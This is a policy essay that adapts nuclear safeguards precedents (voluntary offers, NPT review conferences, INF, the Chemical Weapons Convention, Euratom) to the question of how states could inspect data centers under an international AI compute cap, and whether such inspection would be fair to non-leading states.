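No government or author seems to have drafted a voluntary offer for AI, but the nuclear version can be adapted fairly directly. Suppose a treaty caps the size of training runs and requires inspection in every member state except the United States and China. A French AI company has to admit inspectors to its data center, and it objects that its American competitors do not have to.

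The US president could answer as Johnson did, by promising not to ask anyone to accept inspections that the United States would refuse. The government would then list the country's commercial AI data centers, except those with direct national security significance. It could use the 20-megawatt threshold in the Senate's moratorium bill to decide which sites to include. This would be harder than it was for nuclear power, because American reactors and fuel factories already held federal licenses and the regulator could write the IAEA's requirements into its rules. Data centers hold no comparable license, so Congress might have to pass a law unless the companies agreed to take part.

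An international body would choose a few sites from the list. Following Australia's criteria, it would look for the newest chips and designs, and for data centers that train or run models sold abroad. It could rotate among similar companies, such as Google and Microsoft.

Inspectors in Texas would then give the same notice as in France, see the same records and have the same access to the racks of chips, under the same rules about what they could photograph or take away. The United States could ask for better protection of trade secrets, but the French company would have to get it too. The purpose of the visits here would be to show the French company that its competitors bore the same burden of inspection. Whether the visits could also reveal a breach of the cap is a separate problem.

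The operator could publish an account of the visits, as Exxon did. For example, it could report how many hours of computing it lost and how much staff time the inspectors took.

The program could be small. At the Richland factory's rate of about 55 person-days a year, ten data centers would need 550 person-days. That would take eleven inspectors, since Houck put the average for a Vienna-based inspector at 50 person-days a year. Inspecting every site on a list of 200 would take 220 inspectors, not far short of the IAEA's entire inspectorate, or 44 at a fifth of the full effort. Nobody knows how long a data center inspection would take, but inspecting a few sites would still take a similar fraction of the effort needed to inspect them all.

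One leading state could also begin without the other. In 1967 an American official told Gaja that the Soviet Union would not accept safeguards, and that insisting it do so would block the treaty. The United States and Britain made their offers anyway. West Germany's chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, wrote to welcome Johnson's announcement while conceding that the Soviet Union could not be expected to do the same. An American offer on data centers might likewise reassure France or Japan even if China refused to make one.

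An American offer alone would do much less to reassure the American companies and politicians who object to a cap because China might escape it. They would need a Chinese offer covering data centers of similar importance, with the same procedures in both countries. Such an exchange would still require less of each government than inspection everywhere, because neither would have to open its most secret sites.

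The nuclear offer was politically easy in the United States. Presidents Nixon and Ford reaffirmed it, and the Senate consented to the agreement unanimously in 1980. But thirteen years passed between Johnson's speech and the agreement's entry into force, and an AI data center's original chips would be long out of date after such a delay. Part of the nuclear delay was deliberate. The American offer was to take effect alongside inspections in the states without nuclear weapons, and the big agreements with Japan and the European Community did not come into force until 1977. An AI offer tied to other countries' inspections in the same way would have to wait for those inspections to begin.

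Inspectors would also need somewhere to learn the job. The IAEA trained some of its inspectors and developed some of its techniques at American and British sites. The need is greater for AI, because no international body has experience of inspecting data centers and most of the advanced computing clusters are in the United States. Inspectors who could not enter those clusters would have to practice mostly on smaller or older ones. But too much experimenting would make inspections in the leading states hard to compare with those in other countries. Houck notes that the United States had to keep inspections from turning into a research exercise, because the agreement called for the same procedures as elsewhere.

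### Belfield's trial inspections

Belfield's plan, written in September 2024, is the closest existing proposal. It would build an International AI Agency in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test the most advanced models, then share their data and methods through an international network. Governments would use the regular AI summits to turn the results into common standards. In the fourth phase, they would start checking whether companies met those standards, partly by comparing what each company published with independent findings. They would also try remote monitoring, in which cryptographic methods confirm how chips are used without revealing the content of the computation.

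Trial inspections of data centers come last. Belfield would confine them to the largest clusters and design them to protect trade secrets, because the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for fear of losing such secrets. Inspectors might pick chips or racks at random and check only that nobody had tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. A company might accept this more readily because the job is much narrower than a nuclear inspector's.

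Like the Australian compromise, the plan concentrates inspectors on a few important sites. But inspection would be part of a common system for the agency's members, rather than a voluntary offer like the ones each nuclear-weapon state made because the NPT exempted it. A state that the agency did not certify would also lose access to advanced chips, while the United States risked no such penalty if it withdrew a site from IAEA inspection.

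Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China, given the rivalry between the United States and China, China's objections to the export controls and Western fears of Chinese espionage. Such an agency could show Japan that American data centers were under inspection, but it could not show American companies that their Chinese competitors were. A voluntary offer has an advantage here because China could make one without joining an organization built around American export controls.

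### If the host withdraws its sites

If an AI inspection offer included the withdrawal clause from the American safeguards agreement, Washington could remove a data center from inspection as soon as inspections became inconvenient. A French company could reasonably ask why it should take such an offer seriously.

The right to withdraw matters less for a demonstration than for a treaty that relies on inspectors to catch violations. If inspectors spent two years in a data center without delaying its work or leaking its secrets, that result would still be useful after they left. The IAEA stopped inspecting the Richland factory after less than three years, but Exxon's cost estimate remained just as informative.

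The governments that had complained also knew roughly what the offers would cover. Johnson and the British minister both announced a security exclusion in 1967. The American text, which included a right to remove sites, went to the IAEA's board in September 1976, and the board authorized the agreement by consensus.

An AI offer could still improve on the American terms by adopting Britain's rule, which allows withdrawal only for national security reasons, and by requiring the host to announce every removal publicly. A government that removed its best data centers from the list would then have to explain itself to countries still admitting inspectors, and some of those countries might stop admitting them.

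The security exclusion is a more serious weakness because it can keep an important site off the list from the start. According to Houck, the American list in 1985 included every commercial fuel-cycle plant except the gaseous diffusion plants that enriched uranium, which the government excluded because of their direct national security significance. Those plants also supplied the civil market, and enrichment was one of the most competitive and secretive parts of the industry. The centrifuge plant at Portsmouth was on the list but never began regular operations, so for years the offer left out the working American plants that best fitted Australia's criteria.

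This exclusion would be easier to abuse with AI, because the companies that sell models to the public also sell them to armed forces and intelligence agencies, sometimes from shared data centers. If a single defense contract could keep a site off the list, the United States or China could shield its most advanced data centers and offer inspectors only those that didn't worry foreign competitors.

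## The case that a limited offer leaves the discrimination in place

The Australian compromise suited countries with nuclear factories to protect. Most NPT members had none, so inspections at Exxon's plant in Washington State did not benefit them. They objected that the treaty places fewer obligations on five states than on everyone else, and were still objecting at its review conference in May 2026.

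### What the Non-Aligned states want

The Non-Aligned Movement is a group of about 120 mostly developing countries that formed outside the Cold War alliances. Its members in the NPT set out their position in two working papers in April 2025. In one, *Safeguards* (2025), they call on the nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards, as Japan does, under a new agreement with the IAEA.

The group wants these inspections, unlike the ones at Exxon's plant, to verify that the nuclear-weapon states keep their own promises under the NPT, such as not giving nuclear weapons to anyone. It also wants "baseline data" for disarmament and an end to nuclear exports and technical help to states outside the treaty.

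A baseline matters because disarmament is hard to check after the fact. Suppose Britain gave up its nuclear weapons in 2045. To judge whether it had hidden any plutonium, inspectors would need a good estimate of how much it had. If they had tracked all of Britain's civil plutonium since 2030, they would at least know whether any had moved into the military stockpile since then. They could not learn this by inspecting only a few commercially important sites.

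The group also wants the new agreement to prevent "further diversion" of civil nuclear energy to weapons. This would change more than inspecting additional sites would, because American officials could no longer withdraw safeguarded plutonium for use in weapons. The group describes its agreement as a way to verify existing obligations, but this provision would create a new one, since the United States never promised in the NPT to keep its civil material out of weapons.

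It is less clear how far inspectors would go into the weapons complex. In the companion paper, *Verification* (2025), the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties asks the nuclear-weapon states to place "all their nuclear facilities" under full-scope safeguards. Taken literally, that would include warhead factories in the United States, whereas Japan's nuclear facilities are all civil. The verification paper also urges the five states to declare all their weapons-grade material to the IAEA, while the safeguards paper mentions only material that each government no longer needs for military purposes. A government could agree to the narrower request without revealing the size of its military stockpile.

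Both versions differ from a voluntary offer in law as well as in coverage. The Non-Aligned states insist that legal obligations be kept clearly separate from voluntary confidence-building measures, and that nobody turn voluntary measures into obligations. They seem mainly worried about pressure to treat the Additional Protocol as compulsory. There is some tension in this position, since they want the American offer to become an obligation while the protocol stays optional for themselves. They could reply that they have already accepted binding inspections of all their civil material and the five nuclear-weapon states have not.

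On May 4, 2026, Indonesia repeated the demand at the review conference on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement. The *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) refers delegates to updated working papers on safeguards and verification instead of listing the aims again. Under strict time limits, Indonesia left out several passages of the written text when it spoke, but it kept this one.

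Several governments that spoke next raised other inequalities. In the United Nations' *Main Committee II* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, Kuwait warned against "double standards" and complained chiefly that Israel develops nuclear capabilities outside the treaty without inspection. Mexico wanted disarmament to keep pace with non-proliferation, and Egypt argued that making the Additional Protocol compulsory would upset the treaty's balance of obligations. Uninspected American reactors appear to be a small part of these governments' much larger grievance.

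### What the review conferences agreed to

NPT members normally review the treaty every five years and try to agree on a declaration. In 1985 they welcomed the voluntary offers and asked for a study of whether the IAEA could extend safeguards to more civil sites in the nuclear-weapon states. The 1990 conference ended without a declaration. IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, a history from an Indian defense institute, attributes that failure to disputes over disarmament, nuclear testing and guarantees against nuclear attack.

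The 1995 conference that made the treaty permanent also adopted a set of principles, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Under one of them, safeguards should apply universally once states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. Until then, the nuclear-weapon states should place material they transfer from military to peaceful use under their voluntary agreements.

The fullest statement is Action 30 of the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010). It calls for "wider application of safeguards" to peaceful sites in the nuclear-weapon states, under the voluntary agreements and "in the most economic and practical way possible", taking account of the IAEA's resources. It also repeats that comprehensive safeguards should become universal once nuclear weapons have been eliminated.

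Action 30 gave critics of the limited offers part of what they wanted, since all five nuclear-weapon states joined a consensus that inspections should expand. But it leaves the offers voluntary and sets no number of sites and no date, so one extra inspection would arguably satisfy it.

The timing is a bigger problem for the Non-Aligned states. They want full-scope safeguards now, partly to provide the data that disarmament will need. The conference texts put universal safeguards after disarmament, when no nuclear-weapon states would be left to treat differently. Under that order, a government that keeps its weapons is never required to accept equal inspection.

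Progress on the 2010 plan was slowest on disarmament, the part the critics cared about most. Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson (2015), in *Monitoring Report The NPT Action Plan*, graded all 64 actions for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Of the 22 actions on disarmament, they found forward movement on five, limited progress on six and none on eleven. They rated twelve of the non-proliferation actions as moving forward. They warn that progress was hard to measure because the plan relies on vague verbs such as "encourage" and "facilitate". They also campaign for disarmament, so governments might grade the same record more kindly.

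Germany and Japan complained about unequal inspection in 1967 and later endorsed the Australian compromise. The voluntary offers may have helped their factories, but they did not settle a separate complaint about disarmament. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve states that includes both countries, told the 2026 conference that progress on past commitments remained inadequate, "particularly under the disarmament pillar".

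### The 2026 conference

The four-week 2026 conference ended on May 22 without an agreed text. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also ended without one. The 2026 president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the final draft forward because he saw there was no consensus.

The main obstacle to agreement was a dispute over Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the draft said Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping that sentence, which Iran rejected. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Viet called the sentence "a very important reason" for the impasse, though he said other sections had caused difficulties too.

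The previous two review conferences also failed over issues other than inspections in the nuclear-weapon states. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine.

The 2026 negotiations show how little the nuclear-weapon states would concede on unequal rights. According to Flatoff and Kimball, all five worked together to strip the draft of specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons, even while they quarreled about one another's arsenals. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the passages that negotiators removed or weakened. They removed the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean that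 the five may keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, though keeping it would not have required the five to accept inspections or give up warheads.

### Why more inspections would not be enough

The voluntary offers could lead to inspections at every civil site without changing who may have nuclear weapons.

If the United States also gave up its right to withdraw civil material from safeguards, as the Non-Aligned states want, its civil industry could no longer supply its weapons program, and inspectors would have a real commitment to verify. The government could still make new weapons from its military stocks. A treaty banning further production of material for weapons, on which the 2010 conference called for negotiations, would end another source of supply. The arsenal itself would shrink only with the steps that follow that treaty.

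The critics are partly wrong if they treat inspection as irrelevant to rights. An irrevocable offer covering every civil site would limit what a nuclear-weapon state could do. The existing offers don't, because they cover only some civil sites and the state can revoke them, and adding a few more sites would not make them irrevocable.

India's complaint is harder to answer because it was mainly about who could have nuclear weapons, rather than who was inspected. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended the country's 1998 nuclear tests in a *Foreign Affairs* article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in India's hands if they made the five recognized powers more secure. He also objected that the treaty's extension in 1995 had made the division between nuclear haves and have-nots permanent.

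No American inspection offer could have met that objection. The treaty's members have also refused to move the cutoff date. The 2000 review conference urged India, Israel and Pakistan to join and accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and said they could join only as states without nuclear weapons.

The Non-Aligned states in the NPT also demand that India disarm without conditions, although India helped found their movement. Both India and these states think the treaty treats states unequally, but India was unwilling to disarm while others kept their weapons. States can agree that a rule is discriminatory and still disagree about what an equal rule would be, and the same problem comes up with AI.

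### Complaints about chips and computing

Most critics of concentrated computing are not writing about a compute cap, so applying their arguments to one takes some inference.

The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, an obvious reference to American export controls. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity.

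In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) writes from the position of a country with far less computing power than China. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, discusses proposals to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Countries that cannot train advanced models can still adapt open-weight ones to their own languages and institutions. Gomes argues that if rich countries restrict these models, poorer countries will depend more heavily on a few foreign cloud companies.

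Gomes cites figures that show uneven access to computing. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centers from which companies rent out computing, and only 30 of those countries have regions with the graphics chips used for AI. China and the United States together host 49 regions with such chips, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. Measured by performance, the United States has three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters and China has about 15 percent.

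If these critics turned to a compute cap with voluntary inspection, they could complain about lighter inspection, supplier control or a frozen lead.

A voluntary offer is designed to address the complaint that some states are inspected more lightly than others. Opening more American data centers to inspection under the same procedures would help, just as the inspections at Richland helped a German fuel company.

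A voluntary offer of inspection would not change who controls the supply of chips. A Brazilian university that cannot get an American export license gains nothing when inspectors visit a data center in Texas. The offer would matter only if the license came with conditions. If the United States would sell chips to Brazil only if Brazil accepted inspection, as under Belfield's proposal for certifying importers, Brazil could fairly ask the United States to accept the same inspections. A voluntary offer would be one way to agree, but the United States would still decide who could buy the chips.

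Supplier control also has drawbacks for the supplier. Gomes points to a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million in restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. He argues more broadly that restrictions without a legitimate alternative push users toward places that nobody monitors. One smuggling case doesn't show how often that happens, but it gives the United States a practical reason to care whether others think the rules are fair.

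The AI complaint closest to India's is that the cap would freeze the current lead. If it lets American and Chinese companies keep their most powerful models and stops anyone else from building equivalents, inspecting those companies leaves everyone else just as excluded. It might even annoy those left out, because the inspectors would confirm that the leaders were lawfully ahead.

China is subject to American export controls, but a cap that froze today's ranking would leave it well ahead of every country except the United States. Its diplomats might therefore attack the controls as discriminatory but accept a freeze that Brazil would reject.

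Inspection could contribute to equality less directly, by providing an AI version of the baseline data that the Non-Aligned states want. If an international body knew how many advanced chips each leading state had, governments could later negotiate reductions from that number. But this would require a complete count, which an offer would not produce if it covered only ten of 200 listed data centers and kept the findings confidential, as the American nuclear agreement does.

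### Is one limit for everyone fairer?

Supporters of a compute cap have a good reply to the comparison with the NPT, which is that a cap could set the same limit for everyone. A ban on training any model with more than 10^26 FLOP would apply equally to companies in California, Beijing and São Paulo. Unlike the NPT, it would also restrain the leaders most.

The reply is strongest for a cap on individual training runs. If each chip averaged 4×10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 chips about a month. A country with 1,000 chips would need about eight years, so at first the equal right would be of little use to most countries. But as chips become faster and cheaper, more countries could train up to the limit while the leaders could not exceed it, so the cap would narrow the lead over time.

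A cap on total computing capacity could instead preserve the inequality between states. If it held each state to its current capacity, the United States would keep about five times as much computing as China, by the figures Gomes cites, and most countries would have to stay close to zero. Negotiators could avoid this by giving each state the same limit or one based on population, but the United States would then have to switch off or give up chips, which would make the cap much harder to agree on.

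Even a cap on training runs would favor the leaders if they kept the larger models they had already trained. An American company could use such a model to produce training data for smaller ones that comply with the cap, so its advantage would extend to new products.

Governments could deal with the old models in two main ways. They could set the limit above the largest existing model, so that everyone would be allowed to catch up, but this would permit more of the training that worries the cap's supporters. Or they could make companies retire every model above the limit. This would be the AI equivalent of disarmament, and the companies' customers as well as their owners would fiercely resist it.

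Releasing the large models to everyone would also make access more equal, but it would defeat the purpose of the cap if those models are dangerous. Gomes acknowledges that the same openness that lets a country adapt a model for itself also lets someone remove its safety restrictions. The problem is starker with nuclear weapons, since nobody defends equal rights by proposing to give every state a bomb. Equality would therefore require the states that have bombs to give them up.

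An exemption for military computing could again divide states into two classes. Johnson excluded sites of direct national security significance from inspection, and an AI offer would probably do the same. If the exclusion covered only inspection, secret American data centers would still have to obey the cap, but no outsider could check. If it also covered the cap, the United States and China could train larger models for their armed forces. Other states might formally have the same exemption, but few could use it.

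The power to change the rules also matters, because a cap would need revision as chips and algorithms improved. If Washington and Beijing could raise it by agreement between themselves, other states would be obeying a limit that the two leaders could change whenever it suited them.

A cap could pass these tests and be considerably fairer than the NPT. It would need a limit per training run, a rule for older models, no military exemption from the limit and a shared say in changing it. An inspection offer supplies none of these terms, so they would have to be in the cap itself.

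If a cap on AI also bound the leading AI states, the original reason for making their inspections voluntary would disappear. The NPT exempted the United States from inspection because it had not made the promise that inspectors were checking. Under a common AI cap, the United States would have made the same promise as Brazil, and Brazil could ask why only its own inspections were compulsory.

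## The case for binding inspection of the leading states

Suppose the United States joins a compute cap and offers inspections on the same terms as its nuclear offer. In March an American company starts a training run at a Texas data center that will pass the limit in May. In April the government removes the data center from the list of sites eligible for inspection, and the inspectors leave. The company finishes the run. The United States has now broken the cap without breaking its inspection agreement, and other countries may be unable to prove that it exceeded the limit.

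The NPT sets no limit on a nuclear-weapon state's civil nuclear material, so an American power plant can't exceed one.

A cap would have to be verified, and the United States and China, which have most of the world's advanced computing, would be best able to break it. If host states could cancel inspections, the inspections would be weakest in the states most likely to violate the cap. This argument for compulsory inspection does not depend on fairness, because even a government that cared nothing about discrimination between states would want to know whether its rivals were complying.

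Governments sometimes make such promises without accepting inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, still has no standing system of inspection. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article for War on the Rocks, Daley attributes the failure of later talks to create one partly to disputes over commercial secrecy, defensive research and export controls. The Soviet Union, which helped write the convention, ran a huge secret biological weapons program while it was a party. A compute cap that relied on the leading states' word could fail in the same way.

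### A treaty draft run by Washington and Beijing

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty with compulsory inspection in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they reject voluntary monitoring of chips. They argue that some owners would refuse, and that even if most took part, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

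The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which Belfield estimates is a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first give the coalition's technical body access to all its training code and data. Inspectors at the data center from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so a small company in California might need a Chinese inspector's signature to train a modest model.

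The agreement controls any cluster of chips larger than sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state must register every such cluster and place it in a declared site. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Big data centers can stay where they are, under their current owners. Smaller clusters may go unregistered because they are slow, since even sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

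Inspection at declared sites is continuous. The technical body can use resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use, and it can rerun a computation to check that the operator described it accurately. If the body can't establish what a set of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off. Under the American nuclear offer, by contrast, the host can end an inspection and keep the plant running.

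The draft also has no general national-security exclusion. States must declare military and intelligence data centers above the threshold like any others, although the technical body can rely more on automated monitoring there and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that treating sites differently could hurt the agreement if other states consider it unfair.

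Any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspected hidden site. The host must admit the team within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and until then officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

But the decision to hold a challenge inspection belongs to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. The United States could therefore veto an inspection of a suspected American site. The harm would be limited because monitoring at declared sites doesn't need the council's approval each time, and because both governments would keep spying on each other's AI projects. A veto would also look suspicious. Still, the veto is a serious gap in a system meant for states that don't trust each other.

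Other states that join must obey the same training limits, but they have much less power. The technical body must pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing, but has no such duty to anyone else. The two governments can amend the agreement for all its members. Others may recommend changes, which the council "is not obligated to adopt". The council may also add new members to itself, but only if both existing members agree.

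States that stay out would normally be unable to buy AI chips, and if they tried to build superintelligence they could face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. These terms are far harsher than anything in the nuclear offers. They formally apply to the leading states too, but it is hard to imagine who would make the United States hand over its chips.

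The draft also preserves part of the leaders' advantage. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The draft would let the owners keep running these models, and other states would have no right to use them. Nobody could train the models further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

### Compulsory inspection of powerful states

Powerful states have accepted inspections that they could not lawfully call off, at least for some of their weapons and industries. The table shows how this worked under the US-Soviet missile treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Euratom.

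| | Missile treaties | Chemical Weapons Convention | Euratom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits inspectors | The United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and allies that hosted their missiles | All 193 parties | Civil nuclear operators in every member state, including France, and Britain until the end of 2020 |
| Who chooses the site | The visiting side, mostly from declared sites | The convention's own inspectorate for routine visits to industry; any party for a challenge inspection | The European Commission |
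| Whether the host may refuse | No, within the agreed quota | Not under the convention, but a US law lets the president refuse | No, and a court can order access |

**Missile treaties.** In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The treaty (text at the Reagan Library) required each side to list its missiles, keep them at declared places until it destroyed them, and update the figures every six months.

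The inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, let American inspectors choose a site and name it only after landing in Moscow or Irkutsk. In the first round of visits, they had to name the site between four and 48 hours after landing, and their Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get them there. Up to ten inspectors could spend 24 hours checking any building, vehicle or container large enough to hide a banned missile. The hosts could reject particular inspectors and took any photographs themselves, but they could not refuse the visit.

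A quota on short-notice inspections kept the burden predictable. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts it at 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in total. Inspectors also checked each side's initial declarations and watched the destruction of missiles, which brought the number of inspections in the first year alone to more than 230, according to the reference article *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

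The Soviet Union had once resisted far smaller numbers. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the number of inspections a year summed up the two sides' disagreement over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union would accept three. That summer they settled for a partial ban that allowed underground tests and needed no inspectors.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes the thirty American INF Treaty inspectors who lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made a larger missile, the SS-25, which it allowed. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that the Americans had to make sure that no SS-20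 left the factory inside an SS-25. Inspectors at a data center would have a similar job, because a lawful computation could conceal a banned one, but they could not rule this out by measuring an object's dimensions.

The START I treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and extended inspection to these long-range weapons. It combined on-site inspections with satellite monitoring and regular exchanges of data. The official American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* calls the on-site procedures "extensive and intrusive". Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the INF and START inspection systems.

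These treaties show that rivals can accept inspectors at some of their most sensitive military sites, but the treaties may have been easier to accept than an AI cap would be. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that there is no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that has no ready substitute. The INF Treaty fits that claim, since both sides could still hit the same targets with long-range and submarine-launched missiles. If advanced AI proves decisive in war, a country that gives it up may have no comparable substitute.

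In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) take the more hopeful view that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, each government might want inspectors in the other's data centers badly enough to admit some to its own.

Binding inspection also lasts only as long as both powers want it. The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and later withdrew, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). New START, the last treaty in the series, expired in February 2026.

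The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a cap that applies the same rule to everyone. It took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons for all its parties, with no exempt class like the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, had to destroy them under international inspection. The United States finished in 2023.

The convention also covers ordinary industry, because many chemicals have both civil and military uses. Governments must declare plants that handle certain chemicals above set quantities. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then chooses which of these plants its roughly 100 inspectors will visit. Inspectors can therefore visit an American chemical plant because of what it makes, even if the government would not have volunteered it.

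If one party to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" on the other's territory. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accused state has no vote. It must admit the inspectors, though it can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what they see.

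Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule. The convention requires a large majority to stop an inspection, while their draft AI agreement requires unanimity to start one. If the United States wanted to protect a suspicious site, it would need the support of about thirty other governments under the convention but could block the inspection alone under the AI draft.

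The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 weakened the convention's inspection rules in the United States. It lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security interests, and it forbids inspectors to send samples collected in the country to laboratories abroad. The convention allows no reservations to its articles, so a president who refused an inspection under the act would probably put the country in breach. Scher and colleagues cite the act as a precedent for making private companies obey a treaty, but it is equally a precedent for Congress adding a way to refuse inspections after the negotiations are over.

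In the convention's first 25 years, no government requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that such inspections go unused when a suspected violator is backed by a great power. With AI, the suspect could itself be a great power, and a country that depends on American chips would hesitate to accuse the United States. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest letting unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would also bypass the veto in Scher and colleagues' draft.

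France has accepted compulsory inspection of its civil nuclear industry since the Euratom Treaty of 1957, and Britain accepted it on joining Euratom in 1973. The European Commission's inspectors have a right of access at all times to the places, records and people they need to check civil material. If a company refuses, the Commission can seek an order from the European Court of Justice. Its penalties for breaches range from a warning to putting the company under outside management for up to four months or taking away its nuclear material.

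Euratom inspection was binding on Britain even though it had nuclear weapons. In 2004 the Commission ordered the British government to draw up a plan for an old storage pond at Sellafield because inspectors could not properly check the nuclear material in it. The government could not take Sellafield off the list of sites open to inspection, as it could under its IAEA agreement. Britain had to leave Euratom to end its inspection of the country's civil nuclear industry.

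Euratom's main exemption is for defense, so its inspectors have no access to material in military establishments or material being specially processed for military use. In the civil industry, they check that operators use material as declared, but they do not enforce any limit on how much France may have. So a state can accept binding inspection without a cap. An AI version would require companies to declare what each large computation was for, and inspectors would check the declarations.

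France and Britain also received benefits in return, including a common European market for nuclear materials and equipment, and Euratom is an organization of allies. Euratom is good evidence that a nuclear power can accept compulsory civil inspection, but weaker evidence that the United States would grant the same powers to a body that included China.

### Can two rivals inspect for everyone?

If the United States and China inspect only each other, they may reassure each other but still exclude everyone else. The INF Treaty partly worked this way. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain agreed to inspections on their territory, as the Dutch government's Tractatenblad (1988) records, because American missiles had been based there. They admitted Soviet inspectors but gained no right to inspect Soviet bases.

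A proposal for AI would exclude other countries more completely. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) suggests putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine the chips, and read company messages, code and computing records, but could not change anything. The article describes no role for inspectors from Brazil or France, whose governments would have to accept what the United States and China told them.

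Mutual inspection by the United States and China might give other countries useful evidence of compliance. Chinese inspectors in Texas and American inspectors in Shenzhen would each have every reason to expose a violation by their rival. If neither side complains, Brazil can be fairly confident that neither has found a violation, even if it doesn't trust either government to be honest.

Rivalry between the two leaders protects other states if one of them breaks the cap, but not if they agree to break or loosen it together. They might both want larger models for their armed forces, for instance, and agree not to report each other. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the two of them could also lawfully raise the limit.

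An international inspectorate would help. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Treaties with more members used an international body's inspectors in 47 percent of cases, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. One reason is that a hundred states inspecting one another would have to manage 4,950 separate relationships. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Still, even the larger treaties used international inspectors in fewer than half of cases.

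The rules for deciding where inspectors go matter as much as the inspectors' nationality. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, has nearly the same training limits as Scher and colleagues' draft but a different council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and all the treaty's parties elect the other ten members. Each member has one vote, and a majority can approve a challenge inspection. If all fifteen vote, eight could send inspectors to an American data center over the objections of both the United States and China. If the agency found that a declared training run broke the treaty, it would have to give all parties enough information to judge for themselves.

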